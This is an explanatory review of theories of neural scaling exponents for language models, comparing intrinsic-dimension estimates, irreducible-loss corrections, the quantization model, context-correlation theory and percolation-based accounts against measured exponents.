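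The test also loses power as d grows. Raising d from 3 to 4 lowers 4/d from 1.33 to 1.00, which is easy to detect, but raising d from 50 to 60 lowers 4/d only from 0.080 to 0.067. That difference of 0.013 is smaller than the standard error of 0.02 that Besiroglu and colleagues found for the Chinchilla exponents.

Repeating the artificial experiments at such dimensions would take an enormous amount of compute. At d = 50, cutting the loss to a quarter takes 2^25 times as many parameters, so if the smallest student had 1,000 parameters, the largest would need about 34 billion, and the teacher would have to be larger still.

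## Measurements on language models

Researchers have compared the dimension of a language model's activations with scaling exponents for text, but they measured very different dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension above 90, while Havrilla and Liao measured about 16, and both teams took their results as support for the theory.

### GPT-2 and the inequality

Sharma and Kaplan used existing language models. They took the model-size exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues and measured d in GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019 with a stated 117 million parameters. The theory requires d to be at least 4/0.076, or about 53, and close to that value if the function being learned has no special structure.

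Researchers can measure activations at many points in a transformer. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step then processes each token separately. Until the last layer, the prediction also depends on activations at earlier positions, so only the final-layer activations contain everything that goes into predicting one token. Sharma and Kaplan based their conclusion on that layer. They ran GPT-2 on 10,000 texts and kept only the activations at the last token of each, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that the exponent hardly varies among tokens late in a text.

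The estimate was above 90. They treat it as a lower bound, since nearest-neighbour methods usually underestimate dimensions this high. Maximum likelihood gave smaller values in the later layers, which they thought were probably too low. The dimension was roughly constant across layers, except that the outputs of the first attention layer had only 50 to 80 dimensions. That range includes 53, but they did not count this as a match because the first layer's activations at one position do not determine the prediction.

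A d of 90 satisfies the inequality but would have given a poor forecast. It gives a minimum exponent of 0.044, at which halving the reducible loss takes about 6 million times as many parameters. At the measured exponent of 0.076, it takes about 9,000 times as many. The test was also weak, since any estimate of d above 53 would have passed. Sharma and Kaplan write that equality would have been more exciting. They suggest that the data manifold may have special structure, that the transformer may mix several manifolds together, or that their theory is too simple.

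Sharma and Kaplan also measured the dimension using 1,024 tokens from a single continuous passage and found it was only about 7. The activations from one text apparently form a low-dimensional cluster, while different texts differ from one another in many more ways. They conclude that a single intrinsic dimension may not describe the data well. The estimate of d also depends on how many texts the tokens come from.

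### A match for the data exponent

Havrilla and Liao tested the data exponent by training models with 125 million parameters on three data sets: OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit; SQL database code; and TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written children's stories. They varied the amount of training data, D, over three orders of magnitude and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the test loss against the logarithm of D.

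To estimate the dimension d, they used a model trained on the full data set. They took a random stretch of 1,024 tokens from each test document, sampled 32 tokens from it and recorded their final-layer activations. They then shuffled the activations from all the documents together, applied maximum likelihood estimation with 20 neighbours to batches of 4,096, and averaged the results. On OpenWebText, d was 15.6. With smoothness β = 1, the predicted data exponent is 2/(2 + 15.6), or 0.11.

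The measured exponents for the three data sets were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them, usually higher. TinyStories had the lowest dimension and the largest exponent, as the theory predicts.

The agreement is closer than Sharma and Kaplan found, but the test was not demanding. Guessing 0.125 for every data set would have given errors of at most 0.025. Havrilla and Liao's estimates of d from their checks on model size, network width and position in the text range from 12.9 to 20.0, and any value in that range gives an exponent between 0.09 and 0.13. The formula would therefore have come close even if they had swapped the dimensions of the data sets. TinyStories comes first in both rankings, which is better evidence, but with three data sets this would happen by chance a third of the time.

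The agreement also depends on β. With β = 2, the value that yields Sharma and Kaplan's 4/d, the classical formula gives 0.20 for OpenWebText, about twice the measured exponent. Havrilla and Liao's theorem does not cover β = 2, but their experiment does not show that β is 1 for text.

A more basic problem is that they fitted the total loss, whereas the theory describes the reducible loss. The total includes an irreducible part that never falls, so its slope is flatter than that of the reducible loss. If the irreducible part made up half of the loss on average, the exponent of the reducible loss would be about twice the measured one, and the predictions would be far too low. A large constant would have bent the curves, and they were nearly straight over three orders of magnitude, which limits the size of this correction. But the fixed model size adds another constant, because a model with 125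 million parameters cannot reach the irreducible loss however much data it is trained on.

Cagnetta and colleagues implicitly reject this agreement when they write that no earlier theory had predicted such exponents quantitatively.

### Poorer predictions for model size

Havrilla and Liao tested the model-size exponent on existing families of models. For GPT-2, they took Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 and used OpenWebText in place of OpenAI's unpublished training data. For Pythia, which was trained on a public collection of text called The Pile, they measured each model's loss themselves.

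By their numbers, the predicted exponent for GPT-2 is 2/15.6, or 0.13, about 70% above the measured 0.076. Yet they write that their predictions were too low. The caption of their graph swaps the symbols that the rest of the paper uses for predicted and measured exponents, which may explain the reversal. The possible causes they propose, too little training for the largest models and irreducible entropy in the text, would both make the measured exponent smaller, so they also fit predictions that are too high.

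Because 2β/d is a minimum, a measured exponent below it means that either an assumption has failed or one of the two numbers is wrong. Here the error is probably in the measured exponent, since Kaplan's fit ignores the irreducible loss.

For The Pile, the estimate of d rose from 15.6 with activations from a 410-million-parameter model to 20.0 with activations from a model of about 13 billion parameters. This lowers the predicted exponent from 0.13 to 0.10. Havrilla and Liao describe the estimates as fairly stable. The 29% increase in d is small by the standards of this field, but larger than the 10% that Sharma and Kaplan saw among their student networks.

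### Why the estimates of d disagree

Neither team's prediction is consistent with the exponent it was compared with if it uses the other team's value of d. With Havrilla and Liao's value of 15.6, Sharma and Kaplan's minimum exponent rises to 0.26, more than three times the 0.076 they compared it with. With Sharma and Kaplan's value of 90, Havrilla and Liao's predicted data exponent falls to 0.02, about a fifth of what they measured.

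The estimator probably accounts for some of the gap. Sharma and Kaplan relied mainly on ratios of distances to a few nearest neighbours, while Havrilla and Liao used maximum likelihood with 20 neighbours and fewer points, which tends to give lower values in high dimensions. But a later measurement suggests that the choice of tokens matters more. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) applied the two-nearest-neighbour method to GPT-2 small, the model Sharma and Kaplan had used. The highest estimate in any layer after the initial embeddings was 19.2, less than a quarter of theirs.

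Mabrok used about 1,800 activations per layer, taken from every position in randomly chosen Wikipedia passages. Many must have come from the same passages, so a token's nearest neighbours were often other tokens from the same text. Sharma and Kaplan's result for a single passage shows how low the dimension estimate can fall when this happens. Their main sample had only one token per text, so no neighbours could come from the same text. Havrilla and Liao used 32 tokens per document, more than Sharma and Kaplan's main sample but fewer than taking every position. How often neighbours shared a document would depend on how many documents they used.

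Sharma and Kaplan's sampling seems to match the theory better, because a language model's loss is an average over tokens from an enormous number of texts, and two tokens drawn at random almost never come from the same text. If their sampling is the better match, the higher estimate is more relevant, and the agreement that Havrilla and Liao found is harder to explain.

The estimated dimension also depends on the layer. In GPT-2 small, Mabrok's maximum-likelihood estimates peaked at 23.1 in the middle layers and fell to 11.2 in the last layer. Zoubeirou a Mayaki used the middle layers of GPT-2 and adopted dimensions of 23 for TinyStories, 32 for Wikipedia articles and 45 for OpenWebText. The OpenWebText figure is nearly three times Havrilla and Liao's final-layer estimate for the same data set, although both used maximum likelihood. The estimates varied little between GPT-2 models of 117 million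 and 1.6 billion parameters, as Sharma and Kaplan's theory predicts.

Zoubeirou a Mayaki also reports agreement between dimension and exponent on OpenWebText, but with a d of 45. Both teams could find a match because their measured exponents also differed. Havrilla and Liao's data exponents were all above 0.10, while Zoubeirou a Mayaki's were all below it. Zoubeirou a Mayaki's models were small, and the data experiments used at most 800,000 tokens. The assumed smoothness, β, was also adjustable. The results table lists two different sets of measured exponents for OpenWebText, about 0.04 next to β = 1 and about 0.065 next to β = 1.5. This agreement is weak evidence because a measured exponent cannot depend on the assumed β.

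Other recent estimates are mostly low. Mabrok's two-nearest-neighbour estimates peaked at 19 to 22 across six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, which had 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) obtained 15 to 25 for two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on problems in law, science, programming and mathematics. Anderson took one activation from the end of each prompt, much as Sharma and Kaplan had done with their texts. However, all the prompts for a subject came from one benchmark and shared a format, and there were only 164 programming problems. A narrow set of questions should have fewer dimensions than the whole web, so these figures do not contradict a d above 90 for general text.

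*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports dimension estimates between 5 and 38 for models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Among its Llama models, those with a lower dimension in the last layer tended to answer more questions correctly. This weakly supports Sharma and Kaplan's expectation that better architectures would have a smaller d, but the comparison includes no scaling exponents.

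It is also uncertain whether the activations lie on a manifold. Mabrok cites statistical tests by Robinson and colleagues that rejected this hypothesis for the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Mabrok argues that later layers organise the activations into a smooth surface, and offers the stable dimension estimates and low curvature as evidence. However, estimators can return stable values even for data that do not lie on a manifold.

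### Which exponent should match?

The measured exponent is as uncertain as the dimension. Kaplan et al. reported a model-size exponent of 0.076 and Hoffmann et al. reported 0.34, although both trained transformers on large collections of English text. The value of 4/α is 53 with Kaplan's exponent and 12 with Hoffmann's.

Much of the difference comes from the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann's formula includes and Kaplan's leaves out. Suppose that data are unlimited, so that L = E + A/N^α. Increasing N by 1% lowers the second term by about α%. Since that term is only part of the total, the total falls by a smaller percentage:

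running exponent = α × (reducible loss/total loss).

If a fifth of the loss is reducible, an α of 0.34 gives a running exponent of 0.34 × 0.2 = 0.068, close to Kaplan's value. The running exponent also shrinks as the model grows, while α stays the same. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained by refitting Hoffmann's data, and unlimited training data, it changes as follows:

| Parameters | Total loss | Reducible share | Running exponent |
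|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.59 | 49% | 0.17 |
| 100 million | 2.61 | 30% | 0.11 |
| 1 billion | 2.17 | 16% | 0.06 |
| 10 billion | 1.98 | 8% | 0.03 |

Between 100 million and 1.5 billion parameters, this formula gives an average slope of 0.076, the same as Kaplan's exponent. The exactness of the match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that one curve can yield either number.

The irreducible term cannot be the whole explanation. Kaplan's models followed a nearly straight line down to very small sizes, where the formula predicts a much steeper slope. Part of the reason is that the two teams counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. In a very small transformer, this table holds most of the parameters, so a tenfold increase in the others multiplies the total by much less than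 ten. The loss of small models therefore falls more slowly when plotted against the count without embeddings, which straightens the curve.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributed much of the disagreement between the two teams to this way of counting, combined with the small scale of Kaplan's experiments. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and identified three causes: leaving out the last layer's compute, using a warm-up period too long for small models, and not adjusting optimizer settings for model size. Correcting all three made the results agree with Hoffmann's. Both papers mainly address how to divide compute between model size and data, but the same choices affect the slope of the loss.

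The theory should be compared with the exponent of the reducible loss, because in Sharma and Kaplan's derivation the cross-entropy falls towards the entropy of the data, not towards zero. So 0.34, or 0.35 in the refit, is a better target than 0.076. The first test looks worse against this target. A d of 90 still satisfies the inequality, but the minimum exponent it gives, 0.044, is about an eighth of the measured value.

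Lower estimates of d do better with this target, as the table shows.

| Estimate of d for GPT-2-style models | 4/d | 2/d |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (final layer, one token per text) | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| 45 (middle layers, OpenWebText) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 15.6 (final layer, 32 tokens per document) | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 11.2 (final layer, every token in sampled passages) | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The formula 4/d gives nearly Hoffmann's exponent when d is 11.2 and comes close to Kaplan's when d is 45. Neither match is a successful prediction, because some combination of the four estimates of d, two formulas and two measured exponents was likely to agree. The estimate of 11.2 also comes from the sampling method most likely to understate the dimension of text as a whole.

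None of these estimates clearly violates the inequality if the exponent is 0.34. If the exponent is 0.076, all but the two largest violate it when β is 1, and a dimension of 45 also violates it when β is 2. Whether language contradicts the theory therefore depends on whether one subtracts the irreducible loss, E. E has to be estimated, since no one has trained a model whose loss is close to it. Hoffmann's original fit gave 1.69 and the refit gave 1.82, and a higher E generally goes with a larger exponent.

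### A check that needs no dimension

Havrilla and Liao's two formulas together imply that

α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N).

This relation contains neither d nor β, so anyone with both exponents from the same family of models can check it.

| Source of the exponents | α_N | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's fit | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann's fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu's refit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
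| Mixture of experts, 1 expert | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mixture of experts, 32 experts | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The measured data exponent is higher than predicted in every row. Havrilla and Liao present the first two rows as estimates of exponents in the literature and also run the calculation backwards, from α_D to α_N. For Hoffmann's data exponent of 0.28, they report a model-size exponent of 0.33, almost identical to the measured 0.34, but the formula gives 0.39.

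The mixture-of-experts rows come from Zoubeirou a Mayaki, who applied the check to exponents from *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2025). The measured data exponent exceeded the prediction by 28% with one expert, and the gap grew steadily to 97% with 32. Zoubeirou a Mayaki suggests several causes, including limited data, training schedules and the irreducible loss. He also proposes multiplying the prediction by a factor that depends on the number of experts, though this would describe the gap without explaining it.

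Sharma and Kaplan noticed that published data exponents were slightly larger than model-size exponents in almost every case, contrary to what classical statistics would suggest. Their own argument assumes noise-free data and implies that the two exponents are equal. Besiroglu's refit is consistent with this, as its two exponents differ by less than their standard errors. But text is noisy, so it is unclear why a noise-free formula should apply, and the two exponents are far from equal for the model with 32 experts.

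These failures don't contradict the theorems, which give only minimum exponents. But Havrilla and Liao's close predictions are evidence only if the formulas are nearly exact, and this check suggests that at least one formula is not.

### Reading the dimension off the exponent

Some authors calculate d from scaling exponents instead of measuring it. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (Miñoza, Legara and Monterola, 2026) derives a minimum exponent of 2/d from an analogy between neural networks and a type of differential equation, then rearranges the formula to calculate d = 2/α from published exponents.

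| Data | Published α | d = 2/α |
|---|---|---|
| Language, Kaplan | 0.076 | 26.3 |
| Language, Hoffmann | 0.35 | 5.7 |
| Video | 0.24 | 8.3 |
| Mathematics | 0.38 | 5.3 |

Miñoza and colleagues describe the variation as consistent with the manifold hypothesis, because mathematics is more structured than ordinary language and has a lower dimension. But every positive exponent yields a positive dimension, so any result would have been consistent with the hypothesis. The ranking of the two dimensions adds little support, since the exponents for mathematics and for Hoffmann's language models differ by only 0.03.

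Language appears twice, with dimensions that differ by a factor of almost five. Miñoza and colleagues attribute the difference to Kaplan's large models being undertrained, and they consider 5.7 the more meaningful figure. If the amount of training can change the estimate that much, 2/α does not depend on the data alone. They acknowledge that the exponent also reflects optimisation and data coverage, and they call their values order-of-magnitude estimates.

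Their inequality makes one testable prediction. If α is at least 2/d, then d must be at least 2/α, so an independent measurement of d well below 5.7 would contradict the inequality for Hoffmann's models. The final-layer estimates for language models range from about 11 to over 90, and all are consistent with it. The inequality excludes little, since Sharma and Kaplan's single-passage estimate of 7 would also be consistent with it.

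Miñoza and colleagues also propose estimating d from a small pilot run to forecast the loss of larger models. If the pilot estimate of d is 2/α, converting it back to an exponent returns the same α. The forecast is then an ordinary extrapolation from small models, and estimating d adds no information.

### Compressibility as an alternative

A simpler property of the data than dimension might predict exponents equally well. In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) proposed using a text's compressed size divided by its original size. The compression program, gzip, replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies and gives common symbols shorter codes. Havrilla and Liao cite this work as evidence that low-dimensional structure affects how well transformers perform, although compressibility and dimension are different quantities.

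Pandey generated artificial languages from probabilistic grammars, which are sets of sentence-building rules that each have a probability, and varied the rules to make the text more or less complex. Language models trained on these data sets had different scaling laws, and the text's gzip compression ratio predicted the differences well. Pandey then wrote a scaling law whose constants depend on this ratio. Under this law, as text becomes harder to compress, the best split of a fixed compute budget shifts toward more data and a smaller model.

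Gzip is more practical than intrinsic dimension for forecasting because it runs on raw text in moments and gives the same result every time. Estimating intrinsic dimension requires a trained network, and the estimate can change severalfold with the choice of layers, tokens and neighbours. However, no derivation connects the compression ratio to the exponent. Pandey fitted the relation to artificial grammars, and it could change for natural text, whose regularities often extend beyond the 32 kilobytes over which gzip can find repeats.

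The compression ratio also mixes learnable structure with noise. A file of random letters compresses poorly, but even a tiny model soon reaches the irreducible loss on it, because the model has nothing to learn beyond the frequency of each letter. A long text that gzip compresses equally badly could contain patterns that only a large model can find. The ratio may therefore reflect E more than the exponent. Pandey's results nonetheless make a ranking such as Havrilla and Liao's harder to interpret. TinyStories uses a small vocabulary and simple sentences, so it should be both easier to compress and lower in dimension than OpenWebText, and either difference could explain its larger exponent.

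## Explanations based on the statistics of the data

A compression ratio can rank texts, but nobody has derived a scaling exponent from it. Other theories, most of which don't use dimension, derive the exponent from statistics of the data, such as how often a model needs each fact or skill, or how quickly the correlation between two words fades with distance.

### Learning items one at a time

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a very simple learner that can have a small data exponent. The data are separate items, such as words, each with a fixed label. The learner memorises the label of every item it sees and fails on every other item, even a similar one. In the cell argument, by contrast, all learning depends on nearby points having similar values.

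Suppose the k-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/k^(1+a), which is called a Zipf distribution. After D examples, the learner has probably seen every item with a probability above about 1/D, which means roughly the first D^(1/(1+a)) items. The total probability of all items beyond the n-th is proportional to 1/n^a. Therefore

error ∝ 1/D^(a/(1+a)).

For a = 1, suppose the kth most common item has probability 1/(k(k + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. After 100 examples, the learner has seen most of the ten most common items, and the rarer ones have a total probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. Hutter's more exact formula, 0.886/√D, gives an error of 8.9%. After 400 examples the error is 4.4%, so halving it takes four times the data. At a = 0.1 the exponent is 0.09, so halving the error takes about 2,000 times the data.

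If the probabilities instead fall exponentially with rank, the data exponent is 1. Models with a fixed, finite number of parameters normally have exponents of 0.5 or 1. Hutter therefore conjectured that the small exponents of real networks require data of unbounded complexity.

Word frequencies do not explain the exponent. Hutter tested the theory on the first 20,469 words of a book, and a power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well. But the word frequencies matched a Zipf distribution with a close to 0, for which the formula gives an exponent of 0. The error fell anyway because the passage contains a limited number of different words. If the mechanism applies to language models, the items must be something other than words.

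### Skills as the items

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the items are "quanta", pieces of knowledge or skill that a network either has or lacks. In this model, networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters learns a number of quanta proportional to N, so α_N = a. If each quantum takes a fixed number of examples to learn, Hutter's argument gives α_D = a/(1 + a).

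Together these formulas imply that α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N). Havrilla and Liao's theorems about manifolds imply the same relation, so checking it cannot show which theory is right. The relation fails for language models, which is stronger evidence against the quantization model, which predicts equality, than against the theorems, which only set a minimum.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask required a small network to decide whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. They set a to 0.4, which predicts a model-size exponent of 0.4 and a data exponent of 0.29. The average loss roughly followed these power laws, with more scatter for model size. The loss on a single subtask dropped suddenly once the network or the data set was large enough, so the smooth average combined many sudden drops. The experiment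 shows that the mechanism can produce scaling laws when the subtasks follow a Zipf distribution, but the researchers built that distribution into the task. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) analyzes the same task mathematically.

In the Pythia family of language models, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of at only one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta contribute to predicting each of these tokens, but they acknowledge that a smooth learning process might be a simpler explanation.

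"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tried to measure the frequencies of quanta in text. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped together tokens that would change the model's weights in similar ways in a training step. One group consisted of continuations of number sequences. The measured model-size exponent, 0.083, implies that the size of the kth largest group should be proportional to 1/k^1.08. The measured sizes fell as 1/k^1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent.

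That result is compatible with any value of a from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 and Hoffmann's 0.34. The target of 0.083 is also doubtful, because it comes from a fit without an irreducible loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that including this term nearly doubled the exponent. Well-predicted tokens contribute little to the loss, so their groups may not represent the skills that larger models still have to learn.

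The model treats quanta as independent, although some skills presumably build on others. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's items with data generated by nested rules, like those of a grammar. In the basic version of such data, the learning curve is S-shaped, with the error falling steeply near a dataset size that grows exponentially with the number of levels of rules. Dependence between skills can therefore change the shape of the curve as well as its exponent.

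### A power law in the spectrum

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) starts from the variance of the data along each principal component. In CIFAR-10 images and in Wikipedia text converted to vectors, the variance along the i-th component falls roughly as 1/i^(1 + α_K) from about the tenth component onward, with no gap between a few important components and the rest.

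Maloney and colleagues solve a model that generates data with this spectrum in a very large number of directions, then fits a linear model to random linear combinations of those directions. As in Bahri and colleagues' kernel model, the data and model-size exponents both equal α_K. Maloney and colleagues argue that real networks need nonlinearity to extend the power law beyond the number of input values. On CIFAR-10, a linear layer with more outputs than inputs did not extend it, while a ReLU layer did, with a slightly smaller exponent. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) proves that, for Gaussian data and polynomial nonlinearities, a random layer preserves the exponent, apart from a logarithmic factor.

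This account of the exponent is closer to a restatement of the dimension theory than a rival to it. Bahri and colleagues had already linked the decay of a kernel's eigenvalues to d. Maloney and colleagues simulated data with M independent directions and measured d from how quickly the distance between neighbouring points shrank as they added more points. Their estimate of d was roughly proportional to 1/α_K and did not depend on M.

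But the simulated data vary in all M directions, each narrower than the last, like a version of Sharma and Kaplan's pancake with many thin dimensions. They therefore do not lie on a lower-dimensional surface, so a low estimate of d does not prove that there is a data manifold, even if it correctly predicts the exponent.

The two theories also differ on where the power law ends. According to Sharma and Kaplan, it holds up to a model size that grows exponentially with d. In the model of Maloney and colleagues, the end point does not depend on d. The power law ends when the data set size and the number of features both exceed M, which nobody has measured for text. Beyond that point, the loss is zero if the labels are exact and falls as 1/D if they are noisy.

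### Predicting the data exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent of a language model from two measured properties of text, with no free parameters.

One is how much additional context helps. Let H_n be the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve from only the previous n tokens. As n grows, H_n falls towards the irreducible loss E, and they assume that

H_n − E ∝ 1/n^γ.

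The other is how quickly correlations fade. For a given separation n, they compare how often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart with how often it would by chance. This gives a table with an entry for every pair, and its largest singular value measures the strongest pattern in it. That value falls roughly as 1/n^κ. (Their paper calls this exponent β, which stands for smoothness in the dimension theory.)

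Counts from D tokens have random errors of about 1/√D. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the correlation at that distance stands out from the noise, so 1/n^κ must exceed about 1/√D. The furthest usable token is therefore about n* = D^(1/(2κ)) places back. If the model makes nearly perfect use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to the value of H_n at n*. The reducible loss is then proportional to 1/(n*)^γ, which gives

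α_D = γ/(2κ).

For TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and κ is 0.88. Doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times the data and removes about 20% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times the data.

To test the formula, Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of TinyStories and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They tuned the optimizer for each amount of data and checked that larger models did no better, to ensure that only the amount of data limited the loss.

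| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| κ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured α_D, five smallest data sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured α_D, all data sets fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals. For TinyStories, the exponent falls as the fit includes larger data sets, until its interval barely overlaps the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such a departure when the usable context approaches the longest context the model accepts.

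They also tested a more demanding prediction of the theory, that a model's learning curves for different amounts of context n all have the same shape. The curves should coincide when the loss is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2κ). The curves did coincide on both data sets, and values of κ outside the measured range made the match visibly worse. Llama-style models on TinyStories were an exception, because their curves matched best with κ between 0.6 and 0.7. Those values would give an α_D of 0.23 to 0.27, yet the overall loss of the same models was compatible with 0.185.

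The derivation also requires the model to learn short-range patterns faster than its usable context expands. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss fell faster than the predicted power law once data were plentiful. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to fail this condition and to have smaller exponents. The text therefore determines the exponent only for architectures that meet the condition.

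This is better evidence than any measurement of dimension has given for language. The formula leaves no smoothness to choose, and the predictions match the size of both exponents as well as their order. However, the test has several weaknesses:

- Cagnetta and colleagues could not calculate γ by counting, because text has too many possible contexts. They took it from the losses of the model trained on the most data. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. But the test used the largest training run to predict the curve that led up to it, so it was not a forecast.
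- The WikiText value of γ rests on three points. The correlations in WikiText also fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent should change once the usable context passes that distance.
- They fitted straight lines to the total loss, as Havrilla and Liao did. The error is less serious here because γ also comes from total losses, so the comparison is between two running exponents.
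- The usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. Large commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000.

Measured exponents also vary between experiments on the same text. Havrilla and Liao found no data exponent above about 0.15, even for TinyStories, so the prediction of 0.185 would have been too high for their models. The theory does not give a model-size exponent or any coefficients.

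### Power laws from data without them

Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a scaling law need not come from a power law in the data. They generated random walks on a network of 8,192 nodes with about 50,000 random links and trained small transformers to predict the next node. All nodes were about equally common, and neither their frequencies nor the transitions between them followed a power law. The loss still fell as a power law in both model size and the amount of data, and power laws fitted both curves several times better than exponentials. Giving the network a power-law structure, with a few highly connected nodes, made little difference to the results.

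This is also a problem for the dimension theory. The next node in the walk depends only on the current node, which is one of 8,192 symbols, and Barkeshli and colleagues point out that such symbols have no obvious data manifold.

The result is weaker evidence against explanations of the small exponents found in language. Counting transitions would reduce the loss as 1/D for any finite set of nodes, so a data exponent near 1 needs no special structure in the data. The exponents became small only when Barkeshli and colleagues moved towards real text, training first on sequences that preserved only how often one token follows another in web text, then on text generated by transformers with one or two layers, and finally on the web text itself.

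| Training data | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Pairs of adjacent tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Richer text halved the model-size exponent, but the data exponent changed much less after the first step. Neither the quantization model nor the dimension theory predicts these values, because nobody has measured the frequencies of quanta or the intrinsic dimension for this series.

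Another comparison suggests that the data alone do not determine the exponent. The model-size exponent for web text was 0.35 with the usual method for setting initial weights and learning rates, and 0.50 with a method designed to keep learning consistent as networks widen. The runs also differed in context length and batch size, so the change of method may not account for the whole difference.

### Many clusters or one manifold

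Both Hutter and Michaud's team assume that frequencies follow a power law. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to explain why they would, using percolation theory, the study of how randomly placed links join points into clusters. In Brill's model, the points are possible inputs on a grid, and a link joins two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer for both. Each cluster is a subtask with its own function.

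When links are rare, the clusters are small and separate. At a critical density of links, the cluster sizes follow a power law, and the clusters correspond to the quanta of Michaud and colleagues. Above that density, one giant cluster contains most of the data, and learning it amounts to approximating a function on a single manifold, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory.

Dimension also matters within the clusters, because a network has to approximate the function on each one. If the cluster frequencies alone would give a model-size exponent of a, and the cells within each cluster alone would give 4/d, the overall exponent is eventually the smaller of the two. The exponent for data is eventually the smaller of a/(1 + a) and 4/d.

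On grids with six or more dimensions, percolation theory gives a = 1 and clusters of dimension 4 at the critical density, so both candidates for a ReLU network's model-size exponent are 1. The predicted data exponent is 0.5, compared with 0.37 in Besiroglu's refit of the Chinchilla data. Brill therefore suggests that language models could learn more efficiently from data than they do now.

The model-size prediction is harder to check because it concerns a network's effective capacity. If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, the predicted exponent is 1, almost three times the refitted value of 0.35. If capacity is proportional to the network's width, the predicted exponent is 0.39, close to the refitted value. Brill does not choose between these assumptions, so this is not yet a successful prediction.

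Brill tested the formulas on simulated clusters using nearest-neighbour regression, which copies the value of the closest training point, with a correction for distance. Across 50 random simulations, the loss matched the predictions for both model size and data. But the program was given each point's cluster and the distances within it, and Brill fitted a separate scale factor for every cluster. The test supports the mathematics but does not show that neural networks learn this way or that text has such clusters. Brill expects real data to be near the critical density because data far below it would allow only memorisation, while data far above it would take too long to learn.

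### Telling the theories apart

The theories differ in what a researcher would have to measure and in what anyone has tested so far.

| Theory | Input | α_N | α_D | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan; Bahri and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | 4/d | 4/d | Random teachers, image classifiers |
| Michaud and colleagues | Frequency of skills | a | a/(1 + a) | 500 artificial subtasks |
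| Maloney and colleagues | Spectrum of the data | α_K | α_K | Simulated data |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Value of context, decay of correlations | None | γ/(2κ) | Transformers on two sets of text |
| Brill | Density of links | 1 near the critical density | 0.5 near the critical density | Nearest neighbours on simulated clusters |

An artificial task could separate the effects of frequency and dimension. A researcher could combine many random teachers, each with d inputs, give them Zipf frequencies, and vary a and d independently. With a = 0.3 and d = 4, the dimension theory predicts a model-size exponent of at least 1, while the quantization model predicts 0.3. With a = 0.8 and d = 16, they predict 0.25 and 0.8, respectively. Brill's theory predicts the smaller number in both cases. Brill similarly proposes training neural networks on the simulated clusters.

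Such an experiment would show how networks respond to each kind of structure, but not which kind limits them on text. To find out, a researcher could cut a corpus into blocks of 16 tokens and shuffle the blocks. This would remove almost every dependence longer than 16 tokens while keeping the frequency of each token. On Cagnetta's theory, the loss should level off once the usable context reaches about 16 tokens, and the amount of data at which this happens can be calculated from κ. The dimension theory doesn't involve context length, so it would predict another power law, with an exponent given by the dimension of the shuffled text.

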